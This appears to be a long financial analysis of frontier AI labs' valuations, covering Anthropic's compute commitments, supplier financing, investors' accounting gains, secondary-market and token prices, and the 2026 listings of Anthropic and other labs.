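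Some of the commitments are firm. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can end each of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it, although it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

Other commitments are looser. A week later, Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, about half of which was for leases that had not yet started. Anthropic can get out of some of those leases, and others depend on the landlord finding finance or getting permits. Its contracts with SpaceX for Nvidia-based capacity could cost up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. But Anthropic left out another $125 billion to $150 billion that it expects to spend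 on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. The $895 billion is therefore a poor measure of what Anthropic must pay in a bad year.

The near-term bill is more manageable. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Before the listing, Anthropic had $146.7 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit. The company also has a reason to commit early, because it said short-term computing cost much more than similar capacity under long contracts. It spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, when it made an operating loss of $567 million.

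### Broadcom's four positions

Broadcom, which works with Google on its AI chips, is more entangled with Anthropic than any other supplier. It leases equipment to Anthropic for about $125 billion over five years. It will accept $42 billion of notes instead of cash, which would cover about a third of that rent. It has also been an Anthropic shareholder since November.

Broadcom also guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion borrowed by a company that exists to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Epoch AI counts nearly $50 billion of borrowing behind Anthropic's chips and data centres, and notes that lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Broadcom's promise to step in if Anthropic stopped paying made that kind of lending easier.

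The notes carry 9% interest a year, according to Rijo, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent becomes about $1.09 billion after a year. US government bonds were paying roughly 5%. A lender gains nothing extra if Anthropic becomes very profitable, so the rate mostly reflects Broadcom's view of the chance that it won't be repaid. Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion only weeks before Broadcom agreed to these terms. That valuation is compatible with the high interest rate, since investors can pay a lot for shares in a company that may do extremely well while lenders charge it more because it may fail.

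If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose the rent, hold notes of doubtful value, face claims under its guarantee and own nearly worthless shares. Anthropic has plenty of cash, though, so it may never use the notes.

### Why a supplier might pay more

A financial investor buys a lab's shares for what they may one day be worth. A supplier also gains from selling to the lab, so it can afford a higher price:

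Highest price worth paying = value of the shares + profit on extra sales + value of keeping rivals out

Suppose financial investors think the 2% stake is worth $8 billion, which values the lab at $400 billion. The chip company expects to sell the lab $10 billion of chips but thinks half of those sales wouldn't happen without its investment. At its 75% gross margin, the extra $5 billion of sales would earn it $3.75 billion in gross profit. It could therefore pay up to $11.75 billion for the stake, which would give the lab a headline valuation of $587.5 billion, 47% more than financial investors think it is worth. This calculation excludes any value the chip company places on keeping out rivals.

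A supplier has reason to overpay for a stake in a lab only if the investment brings in chip sales it would not otherwise have made. That reason should be strongest when the lab is short of cash, as OpenAI was in 2025, and weaker when it has plenty, as Anthropic did even before its listing. But even a rich lab has to choose whose chips to use. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so each of those companies has some reason to pay more for a stake to win Anthropic's orders.

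There is some evidence that corporate investors pay more than independent funds. Gompers and Lerner, in *The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success* (1998), compared the two groups' venture investments in America and found that companies tended to pay higher prices. But the premium was no larger when the start-up's business fitted the investor's own. If the companies had been paying for extra sales, it should have been larger in those cases. Those deals were tiny compared with today's, though, and few of the start-ups can have been as important to their investors as customers as AI labs are now.

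Being a supplier can also get an investor a lower price, as it may have done for Google in the spring. But Zinner reports that Google's agreement dates from March 2026, soon after the February round, so the low price may be due more to timing than to favours. Timing is a weaker explanation for Amazon, which signed in April and paid the same price. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an investor's price is too high or too low from the fact that it is also a supplier.

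### How much of the money goes in circles

The suppliers' investments are small compared with what the labs have agreed to spend with them, so most of the money for these contracts has to come from elsewhere. Leaving aside Google's earlier purchases, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have put at most $39 billion into Anthropic, about a seventh of the $276.2 billion minimum that it owes them. Microsoft and Amazon have promised OpenAI $63 billion, about a sixth of what it has agreed to spend with them.

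Much of the money Anthropic spends on computing now comes from customers. In the first half of 2025, the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, but a year later that share had fallen to 55%. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $9.9 billion on computing, or 58% of revenue. More than 11,900 customers had each paid it at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 250 had paid more than $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy its models, so some of this revenue comes from companies that both invest in Anthropic and supply its computing. Microsoft and SoftBank together accounted for about 9% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. If the share at Anthropic is similar, its growth can't be mainly circular.

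Financial investors have often paid the same price as suppliers. The sovereign fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's February round, in which Microsoft and Nvidia also invested, and four financial firms led the one in May. This is good evidence that suppliers alone didn't inflate those valuations. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's $852 billion round in March. Amazon's $50 billion and Nvidia's $30 billion made up about two-thirds of the $122 billion raised, so financial investors bought only a small part of the round. But SoftBank and MGX paid 47% more in November, which suggests that the March price wasn't far above what other investors would accept.

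Supplier finance is much older than AI. General Motors set up a lending company in 1919 so that more people could buy its cars. A supplier often knows its customer's business better than a bank does, and can resell the goods if the customer stops paying. The record is mixed. In 1998 the telecoms equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young network company that bought its equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, when so many telecoms companies were in trouble that used equipment fetched very little.

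### What happens if a lab can't pay

Nvidia put $58.1 billion into AI companies' shares in nine months, almost as much as it spent buying back its own (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). An analyst called the company "double exposed" because a slowdown would reduce both its sales and the value of its stakes. Losing the sales would be far worse than losing the stakes, which Nvidia could survive because it reported $115.8 billion of revenue in its latest quarter alone.

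PitchBook (2026) sees a similar double risk for Anthropic. Amazon and Google are its largest investors and also its largest sources of revenue, so if either pulled back, Anthropic would lose sales and funding together. Suppliers differ enormously in how much they depend on Anthropic in return. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, divided the yearly value of each commitment by the supplier's revenue:

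| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale (data centres) | about 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Akamai (cloud services) | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google could absorb the loss of Anthropic's payments, although their Anthropic shares would also lose much of their value. Nscale probably couldn't, and its lenders would lose money too. Jacobson and von Schedvin's *Trade Credit and the Propagation of Corporate Failure* (2015) used Swedish bankruptcy records to show that suppliers that had extended credit to a failed customer were more likely to go bankrupt themselves, because they lost both the money they were owed and the customer's future orders. Most of those companies were small, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to Broadcom or Nvidia,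 but both causes would apply to them.

Central banks are mainly concerned about debt. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the big technology companies, mostly as debt. It warned that because AI companies were increasingly tied to lenders and to each other, a fall in share prices could also cause losses on loans. Defaults can spread the damage beyond investors, because lenders may respond by lending less to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

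If Anthropic failed because customers preferred a rival, its suppliers could rent the computing capacity to that rival. They would have far more trouble finding another customer if demand for AI fell everywhere, because OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion of computing contracts that AIStockWire tracks. The next-largest buyer, Microsoft, has signed contracts worth $70.9 billion.

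## How one round spreads into investors' accounts and secondary markets

In May 2026 investors bought about 6% of Anthropic at the full price, and that price changed the recorded value of shares that nobody had sold. Amazon's paper gain from the revaluation was larger than its operating income for that quarter. Anthropic booked a very large loss because its valuation had risen.

### Two ways to record the same stake

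Under fair value accounting, a company that owns part of a lab records what the stake would sell for, and an increase usually counts as profit. Under the equity method, it starts with what it paid, then adds its share of the lab's profits or subtracts its share of the losses. Companies generally use the equity method when they have significant influence over another business but don't control it. Accountants usually presume a company has significant influence if it holds at least 20% of the votes.

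Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for part of a lab. The lab loses $8 billion over the next year and then sells new shares at a price that values it at $200 billion. After the sale, the investor owns 25% of the lab.

| | Fair value | Equity method |
|---|---|---|
| Stake at the start | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Effect on the investor's profit | +$40 billion | −$2 billion |
| Stake at the end | $50 billion | $8 billion |

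The stake and the lab are identical in both columns, and no cash has reached the investor in either. (An equity-method investor would usually also book a gain when outsiders put money into the lab, because it then owns part of that money. The table leaves this out.)

Amazon accounts for its Anthropic shares using a method similar to fair value. According to its annual report for 2025 (Amazon, 2026), it records them at cost and changes the figure only when it observes a new price or decides that the stake has lost value. The equity method probably doesn't apply because the shares carry no votes. Amazon estimates the value of its convertible notes every quarter, but those gains go directly into shareholders' equity and reach profit only when the notes convert into shares.

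### Amazon's gains

By the end of 2025, Amazon had invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic and valued its holdings at $60.6 billion, three-quarters of it in convertible notes. Amazon had included about $12.8 billion of the gain in its 2025 profit, in a year when its net income was $77.7 billion. Another $39.5 billion was recorded in equity, where it would stay until the notes converted.

Amazon's reported profit therefore depends partly on when notes convert. A conversion in early 2026 added about $3 billion to profit, although Amazon had already recorded that gain in equity by December. On 31 December, Amazon still valued its preferred stock at the price of the September 2025 round, while its estimate for the notes already allowed for share sales that it expected. It raised the preferred stock's recorded value by about $12 billion after the February round.

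The May round had a much bigger effect. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax "other income" for the second quarter, mostly from Anthropic, compared with operating income of $27.5 billion. The preferred stock it held rose in value by $50.5 billion, which was 62% of the $80.9 billion pre-tax profit in Thrift's (2026) *Amazon Q2 2026 Earnings*. Net income more than tripled to $62.6 billion. But over the twelve months to June, Amazon spent $7.6 billion more on property and equipment than its operations brought in. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), writing for S&P Global, cautioned that Amazon had beaten earnings forecasts by an unusually wide margin because of the Anthropic gain.

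In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's operating income rose 61% from a year earlier, but its net income fell from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion (Amazon, 2026). The 2025 quarter had included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic, which held no new round in the 2026 quarter. In July, investors were trading Anthropic shares among themselves at well above the May price, but Amazon evidently didn't raise the value of its own stake to match.

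Amazon's gain therefore reflects the price of the May round, not a separate judgment of what Anthropic is worth. AllMind's description of it as that price "appearing in an investor's own filing" is about right. Amazon knows Anthropic well as a supplier and customer, but its accounting method leaves it little room to use that knowledge unless it thinks the stake has lost value.

Such gains can reverse. Thrift gives the example of Rivian, an electric-vehicle maker whose falling share price helped push Amazon to a net loss of $2.7 billion in 2022. Amazon had to record that fall because Rivian was publicly listed. With a stake in a private lab, it would have had to do so only if it saw a sale at a lower price or concluded that the stake was impaired. The recorded values of private stakes therefore tend to rise as soon as a round closes but lag when a lab loses value.

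### Alphabet, SoftBank and Microsoft

Alphabet accounts for private shares much as Amazon does. In the first quarter of 2025, it recorded an $8 billion gain on a private company that it didn't name. The company was probably Anthropic, which had just raised money at a $61.5 billion valuation.

SoftBank records its OpenAI stake at fair value and counts changes in that value as profit or loss. In the six months to September 2025, this produced a gain of about ¥2.16 trillion. Part of the gain came from shares that SoftBank hadn't bought yet but could still buy at the March price.

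Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI.

| Investor and lab | Period | Effect on the investor's profit | Investor's profit for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic | April–June 2026 | +$50.5 billion before tax | $80.9 billion before tax |
| Alphabet, probably Anthropic | January–March 2025 | +$8 billion before tax | about $42 billion before tax |
| SoftBank, OpenAI | April–September 2025 | +¥2.16 trillion before tax | ¥2.92 trillion after tax |
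| Microsoft, OpenAI | July–September 2025 | −$3.1 billion after tax | $27.7 billion after tax |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | October–December 2025 | +$7.6 billion after tax | $38.5 billion after tax |

SoftBank and Microsoft both owned shares in OpenAI, but in the summer of 2025 SoftBank reported a large gain on its stake while Microsoft reported a $3.1 billion loss. Microsoft's figure was more useful to outsiders because they could use it to estimate OpenAI's losses, which no funding round had revealed. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so its loss implied that OpenAI had lost at least $11 billion in three months.

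Even that figure may reflect more than OpenAI's operating performance. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 but a net loss of $60.4 billion, and the difference came from financial instruments that became more valuable as the company did. If Microsoft's share of the losses included some of those charges, the same rise in OpenAI's valuation would have increased SoftBank's profit and reduced Microsoft's.

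Microsoft's gain at the end of 2025 came from OpenAI's corporate restructuring that October, not from OpenAI's profits. Microsoft valued its stake at about $135 billion, but it didn't record the stake at that amount because it used the equity method.

### Anthropic's $104 billion loss

Anthropic lost $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Of that loss, $94 billion was an accounting charge related to its financing agreements, and $1.26 billion, or about 1%, came from running the business. Its $42 billion loss in 2025 also included a large accounting charge, of $34 billion, according to Dina's *We must pay Google the difference* (2026).

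One convertible note can produce a very large charge of this kind. Suppose Anthropic borrowed $1 billion through a note that converts into shares at $20.93 each, the lowest price in the May round. The holder could claim about 47.8 million shares, worth $28.1 billion at the May price of $589.01. Anthropic would record a debt of roughly that size and count the $27.1 billion increase as a loss, even though it will settle the debt in shares rather than cash. When the note converts, the debt becomes part of shareholders' equity.

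The charge reflects a real cost, since Anthropic has to hand over shares that it could otherwise have sold for $28.1 billion, and its other shareholders will own less of the company. But a fully diluted valuation already counts the shares that note holders will receive, so an investor who works out a price per share from that valuation and then subtracts the $94 billion counts the same cost twice. Mowshowitz dismisses the first-half loss for a similar reason, arguing that the notes were "already de facto converted".

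Operating results are a better guide to the business, though they also need careful reading. According to Rijo, Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without them, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives an adjusted operating margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. That measure also excludes share-based pay, an exclusion that is harder to justify because issuing shares to staff reduces other shareholders' stakes.

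Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, and Nolan attributes most of it to the rising value of the notes. Anthropic had held no funding round since May, so it must have raised its own estimate of their value. That estimate is one of the few signs of how a lab values itself between rounds. It isn't independent, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, but it draws on information that outside investors lacked. The public saw the figure only in November, less than three weeks before the listing.

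Cape Fear Advisors sums up the relationship as "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge." This fits the notes well: Amazon's notes, including those that converted during the year, gained about $37 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's charge was $34 billion. The two companies made separate estimates, so the figures were unlikely to match exactly. The saying fits preferred stock less well, because a company doesn't normally book a loss when its existing shares become more valuable. Amazon's $50.5 billion gain in the second quarter was on shares it already owned.

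### Mutual funds' marks

Investors can buy into or leave an American mutual fund on any business day, so the fund needs an up-to-date value for everything it owns, including shares in private companies. Each fund group makes its own estimate, so in principle groups that hold the same lab's shares could value them differently and revise those values without waiting for a new round.

In *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*, Agarwal, Barber and colleagues (2023) found that mutual funds changed the price of a private holding only about once every two and a half quarters on average. Different fund groups priced the same shares differently, and they made their biggest changes when the company raised money again.

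Anthropic's rounds of September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 were five and three months apart, less than the average time between funds' price changes. A fund that updated at the usual pace would have followed Anthropic's rounds or even fallen behind them. Fund marks should be more useful for a lab that goes a year or more without selling shares, because funds then have to estimate its value themselves.

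Slow updates also cost some savers money. Suppose a fund has 5% of its assets in Anthropic shares priced at $259.14, which fits the February valuation. When the fund raises that price to $589.01, its total value rises by 6.4%. Anyone who learns of the new round and buys into the fund before the update gets part of that gain at the expense of existing savers. Agarwal and colleagues found that funds' returns after new rounds were predictable in this way, which would be unlikely if the funds had kept their prices current.

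Funds sometimes depart from the price set in the last deal. Fidelity helped to finance Elon Musk's $44 billion purchase of Twitter, now X, in 2022. By August 2024 it had cut its estimate of its stake's value by almost 80%, although there had been no new funding round. In March 2025 xAI absorbed X in a share swap that valued X at $33 billion after debt, several times what Fidelity's estimate had implied. The swap price doesn't prove Fidelity wrong, because Musk controlled both companies and no outside buyer had to agree to it.

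Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 regulatory filings that named Anthropic between January and mid-July 2026, most of them lists of funds' holdings. Even a hundred funds that copy the price of one round add no new evidence about Anthropic's value. Funds' valuations are useful when they change between rounds or differ between fund groups on the same date. A wide spread is at least a rough measure of how uncertain the value is.

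### Trades between investors

Buyers and sellers on the secondary market put their own money behind a price, and they can do so at any time. In spring 2026, buyers preferred Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that one broker, Next Round Capital, was struggling to find buyers for about $600 million of OpenAI shares while its clients had $2 billion ready to spend on Anthropic's. Anthropic didn't overtake OpenAI in valuation until May, so the secondary market provided some information that the latest rounds did not.

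They were a poorer guide to how far prices would move. The table compares the valuations implied by July's trades with those from the earlier rounds and the November share sales.

| | Last round | July trades | November sale | Rise from July to November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $1.2 trillion | $1.49 trillion | 24% |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $908 billion | $1.25 trillion | 38% |

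July's buyers were right that both companies were worth more than in their last rounds, but they paid a large premium for Anthropic and a small one for OpenAI, whose valuation then rose faster. OpenAI's revenue growth picked up that summer, so some of the difference came from news that July's buyers didn't have. The comparison is also very small, covering only two companies over four months.

Anthropic's July price also rested on very few trades. If a company restricts transfers and its staff expect a listing soon, a few eager buyers can set the price for everyone. Many quoted prices are offers to buy or sell rather than completed trades. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for private shares, warns readers not to rely on secondary-market figures as fair value or as prices at which they could trade. The warning is more convincing because a marketplace has an incentive to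 make its prices look dependable.

### Pooled vehicles and tokens

Most people can't buy a lab's shares directly, so they buy part of a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to pool investors' money and hold one investment. Some vehicles own the lab's shares, while others own part of another vehicle, and each may charge its own fees.

Suppose someone puts $100 into a vehicle that takes 5% and passes the rest to a second vehicle, which also takes 5%. Only $90.25 goes into shares. If the market price values the lab at $1.2 trillion, this investor is in effect buying at a valuation of $1.33 trillion. If the shares then double to $180.50 and each vehicle keeps 20% of its investors' profit, the second vehicle takes $17.10 and the first takes $12.68. The investor is left with about $151, a gain of 51%.

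Listed funds can add a further markup. Destiny Tech100, a fund listed on the New York Stock Exchange, held its Anthropic exposure through a vehicle called Magnitude ANC III and valued it at $134 million, or 18% of the fund's assets, in a filing examined by Cape Fear Advisors. Destiny's own shares can trade above or below the value of its assets, and in April 2024, soon after the fund listed, they briefly traded at more than ten times that value. A lab valuation worked out from that share price would mostly have reflected the shortage of other ways to invest.

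Some issuers sell digital tokens that are supposed to follow the price of a lab's shares. They usually say they back the tokens with shares or a stake in an investment vehicle, but the buyer has a claim on the issuer, not on the lab. In 2026, Anthropic warned about unauthorised sales of its shares and said it would treat transfers its board hadn't approved as void. Tokens linked to its shares fell by 34% to 40%.

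A token is worth roughly the value of the shares multiplied by the chance that its holder can ever collect that value. Anthropic's business hadn't lost a third of its value overnight, so the fall in the token price suggests that buyers had become less confident of collecting. If the shares' value was unchanged and buyers had previously thought the tokens completely safe, they now put the chance of collecting at 60% to 66%. If they already had doubts, they now put it even lower. The token price was a poor measure of Anthropic's value even before the warning, because nobody could tell how much legal risk had lowered it or scarcity had raised it.

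## How private prices fared in listings, sales and bankruptcy

Until 2026, outsiders could usually compare a frontier lab's private price only with another private price. That year, Anthropic, two Chinese labs and SpaceX (which owns xAI) sold shares on stock exchanges. OpenAI also asked for a price that investors refused to pay, and the chatbot company Character.AI went bankrupt. These events give a first idea of which private investors had paid too much.

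### What Anthropic's May investors gained

Investors paid $589.01 for each Anthropic share in May, and the company listed at $83 a share in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*, puts the listing price 41% above the May price. That would make sense if Anthropic had split each share into ten before listing, which would adjust the May price to $58.90.

The company's valuation rose by more than the share price did, from $965 billion to about $1.49 trillion, or 54%. Most of the difference is new money:

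- The existing shares at the new price: $965 billion × 1.41 = $1.36 trillion
- Money raised in the listing and the private placement: about $0.12 trillion
- Total: about $1.48 trillion

The investors paid $119.5 billion, but about $2 billion of it went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. The last $10 billion or so of the valuation may come from shares issued since May, or from rounding.

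The same correction applies to people who bought Anthropic shares from other investors in July at a valuation of $1.2 trillion. If the number of shares hadn't changed since May, they paid about $73 a share and had gained about 13% by the listing, roughly half the rise in the company's valuation over that period. Fees would have reduced that gain for anyone who bought through a pooled vehicle.

A gain of 41% in under six months is far more than investors normally require, so by this measure the May price was too low. A rising stock market doesn't explain the gain, because American share indexes were at seven-month lows on Anthropic's first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Run-rate revenue rose by 72% between the May announcement and the end of October, so buyers at the listing paid less per dollar of revenue than the May investors had.

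Anthropic could probably have charged more for its shares. It had planned to sell 825 million at $70 to $78 and sold 980 million at $83, not counting an extra allotment for the banks. Stanciuc cites a report that institutions placed orders worth about $400 billion, nearly five times what they could buy. That figure overstates demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of an order often ask for more than they want.

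The share price then moved so much that any comparison depends heavily on its date. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported an opening price of $111.50. The shares fell to $73.85 the following week, well below the offer price, before closing at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The share price reached its record on 4 December. The table shows the value of the whole company at each price, using the 17.95 billion fully diluted shares implied by the $1.49 trillion figure.

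| Date | Share price | Fully diluted valuation | Gain since May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | $1.49 trillion | 41% |
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | $2.00 trillion | 89% |
| 19 November, close | about $97 | $1.74 trillion | 65% |
| Following week, low | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion | 25% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.91 trillion | 81% |
| 4 December, high | $124.17 | $2.23 trillion | 111% |

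The May investors were ahead at every one of these prices, so the prices don't suggest that they overpaid. Anthropic's market value moved above and below the $2 trillion that some of its backers had expected in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) describes the listing as falling short of that figure, which is true of the offer price. But the first trades reached $2 trillion, the following week's low was a third below it, and the early December price was above it again.

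Anthropic published no new accounts in those two and a half weeks. On the morning of 4 December, its shares fell 7.8% from their record within 17 minutes of the market opening, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). The fall reduced the company's fully diluted value by about $175 billion, more than OpenAI was worth in October 2024.

Reports of Anthropic's market value can also mislead because they use different share counts. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) and *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (每日经济新闻, 2026), which gave $1.57 trillion at about $119 a share, both seem to have used around 13 billion shares, so their figures were probably not fully diluted. *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (Moadel, 2026) put the market value near $905 billion, which fits fewer than 8 billion shares. Anyone who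 compared that with May's $965 billion would conclude that Anthropic had lost value, even though its share price had roughly doubled.

### Who could sell and who had to buy

A stock market should price a company better than a private round does because pessimists can take part, but most of them could do little in Anthropic's first weeks of trading. The company sold 1.127 billion shares to the public, about 6.3% of the fully diluted total, which is almost exactly the portion that investors bought at the full price in May.

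Existing shareholders usually sign a lock-up before a listing, which stops them from selling for a set period, often about six months. Moadel names the coming end of Anthropic's lock-up as a risk to the share price. Until then, employees and early backers who think the shares are too expensive can't sell them. The small supply of shares also makes them harder and more expensive for short sellers to borrow. The early public price therefore reflects optimists' views more than pessimists', much as a private price does, though anyone who received shares in the offering can sell them immediately.

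The banks that ran the offering sold 147 million more shares than the basic deal included, with an option to buy them from Anthropic at the offer price. If the price had fallen before they used the option, they could have bought the shares in the market instead, a common source of support for new shares. They bought all 147 million from Anthropic by 20 November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) pointed out that this ended the need for market purchases. The low the next week, when the shares fell below $83, was therefore more informative.

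Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026), and funds that track the index must then own its shares, whatever the price. Traders can buy beforehand in the hope of selling to those funds, and the German article *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggested that the coming addition could push the shares up further. How much of the rise in early December came from such purchases is unknown. If much of it did, the price may fall back once the funds have finished buying.

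The offer price is therefore a better basis than the December record for judging the May round. Professional investors set it when they had the prospectus and before any index fund had to buy. But the company still chose the date of the sale, and the banks chose who received shares.

### SpaceX and the Chinese labs

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors who bought its shares also bought a stake in xAI, but the listing doesn't show how much xAI was worth. When SpaceX absorbed the lab in February 2026, the share swap valued xAI at $250 billion and reportedly valued the rest of the company at $1 trillion. SpaceX was expected to list at $1.8 trillion. At that valuation, xAI could have been worth nothing if the rest of the company had gained 80% since the swap, or three times its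 February value if the rest had gained only 5%.

Subtracting an estimate for SpaceX's other businesses from its market value gives an unreliable figure for xAI, because a small percentage error in the estimate causes a much larger one in the remainder. Suppose an analyst values the rockets and satellites at $1.55 trillion, which leaves $250 billion for xAI. A 10% error in the first figure would change the second by $155 billion, or 62%. SpaceX's share price is also volatile. On 5 August it fell by nearly 13% in early trading, which 每日经济新闻 reported as a loss of $210 billion in market value, equal to most of what SpaceX had paid for xAI.

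The February price was also weak evidence, since Elon Musk controlled both companies. Even a separate price for xAI would only partly reflect the value of Grok and the lab's research, because it would include xAI's data centres.

Zhipu and MiniMax are easier to interpret because each is mainly an AI lab. According to press reports, Zhipu's last private valuation was about $3.4 billion and MiniMax's was a little over $4 billion, both in 2025. Their Hong Kong offer prices in January 2026 valued them at about $6.6 billion and $6.5 billion. Each raised roughly $0.6 billion by listing. Excluding that money, Zhipu's value had risen by about 75% since its last private valuation and MiniMax's by about 40%. MiniMax's share price then doubled on its first day of trading, so its private investors and the buyers in its offering had both paid less than the market would.

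Few shares were for sale in Hong Kong, too. Cornerstone investors, who commit to buying a fixed amount before an offering and agree to hold it for some months, took a large part of both offerings. With so few shares left to trade, a modest number of eager buyers could double the price.

All of these companies listed for more than their last private valuations, but this is limited support for private prices because a company whose shares would sell for less than in its last round can usually wait. OpenAI had expected to list in 2026 and didn't.

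### The price OpenAI couldn't get

In September 2026 OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, links the cut to investors' objections and a fall in AI companies' shares. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that people familiar with the talks called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing. That description implies that OpenAI could have managed without the money.

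The lower price didn't attract enough buyers either. OpenAI gave investors until 30 October to commit, and some reduced their planned investments. The *Financial Times* reported, and CNBC confirmed, that the company was now seeking no more than $20 billion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), which summarises both reports, adds that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and planned to approach wealthy individuals and firms that manage rich families' money. The total had reached $15 billion by mid-November. The listing has moved to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

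The reports conflict on whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new investment. The *Financial Times* gave it as a post-money figure, while AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026) treats it as pre-money. With $15 billion to $20 billion raised, the two readings differ by less than 2%.

OpenAI responded to weak demand by lowering its price and selling fewer shares. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it found buyers for about $15 billion of shares, half of what it had first wanted to sell. Selling the full $30 billion would presumably have required an even lower price. A few weeks later, Anthropic had far more orders than shares. OpenAI's headline valuation was therefore probably too high and Anthropic's too low, which would make Anthropic's real lead larger than the two figures suggest.

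A table of funding rounds omits all of this. It shows OpenAI's valuation rising by 47% between March and November, but not the $1.4 trillion valuation that investors turned down. Private labs' recorded valuations rarely fall, partly because companies withdraw or shrink a round before they accept a lower price. Investors' refusals did affect the price here, and outsiders know about them only because people involved in the talks spoke to journalists.

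OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, at least for the moment, which gave investors a reason to hesitate. EconoTimes reported that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Buyers in November were paying 25 times that revenue. Most of Anthropic's private rounds valued the company at about 12 times the run rate it reached five or six months later. For OpenAI's November price to match that multiple by next spring, its run rate would have to roughly double, to about $104 billion.

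The gap between public and private multiples didn't last. Anthropic listed at 18 times its revenue run rate of $81 billion, a lower multiple than OpenAI's private investors had paid. By 3 December its shares had closed at about $121, or nearly 27 times the same revenue, which is slightly above OpenAI's private multiple.

### What the prospectus added

Before October 2026, no public document contained audited figures for Anthropic, as AllMind noted in its preview of the listing. Outsiders had run rates from the company's announcements and other figures from the press. With the prospectus, they could check these figures. The table compares each run rate with four times the revenue for the same quarter.

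| Run rate given for | Run rate | Quarter's revenue | Quarter's revenue × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $5 billion | $1.38 billion | $5.5 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion |
| July 2026 | $65 billion | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion |

By this test, Anthropic reported its run rates honestly. The February figure looks low because sales more than doubled from one quarter to the next, so revenue was far higher in March than in January. The press's first-quarter figure of $4.8 billion, which Augment had included in its attempt to reconstruct the prospectus in advance, was also accurate.

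Anthropic earned most of its $4.59 billion of 2025 revenue late in the year. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, gives $1.16 billion for the first half of that year, so the last quarter must have brought in about $2.05 billion, or 45% of the year's total. The annual accounts are audited, but Rijo notes that the 2026 results are not. The figures that mattered most to buyers in November had therefore been checked less than those for 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller.

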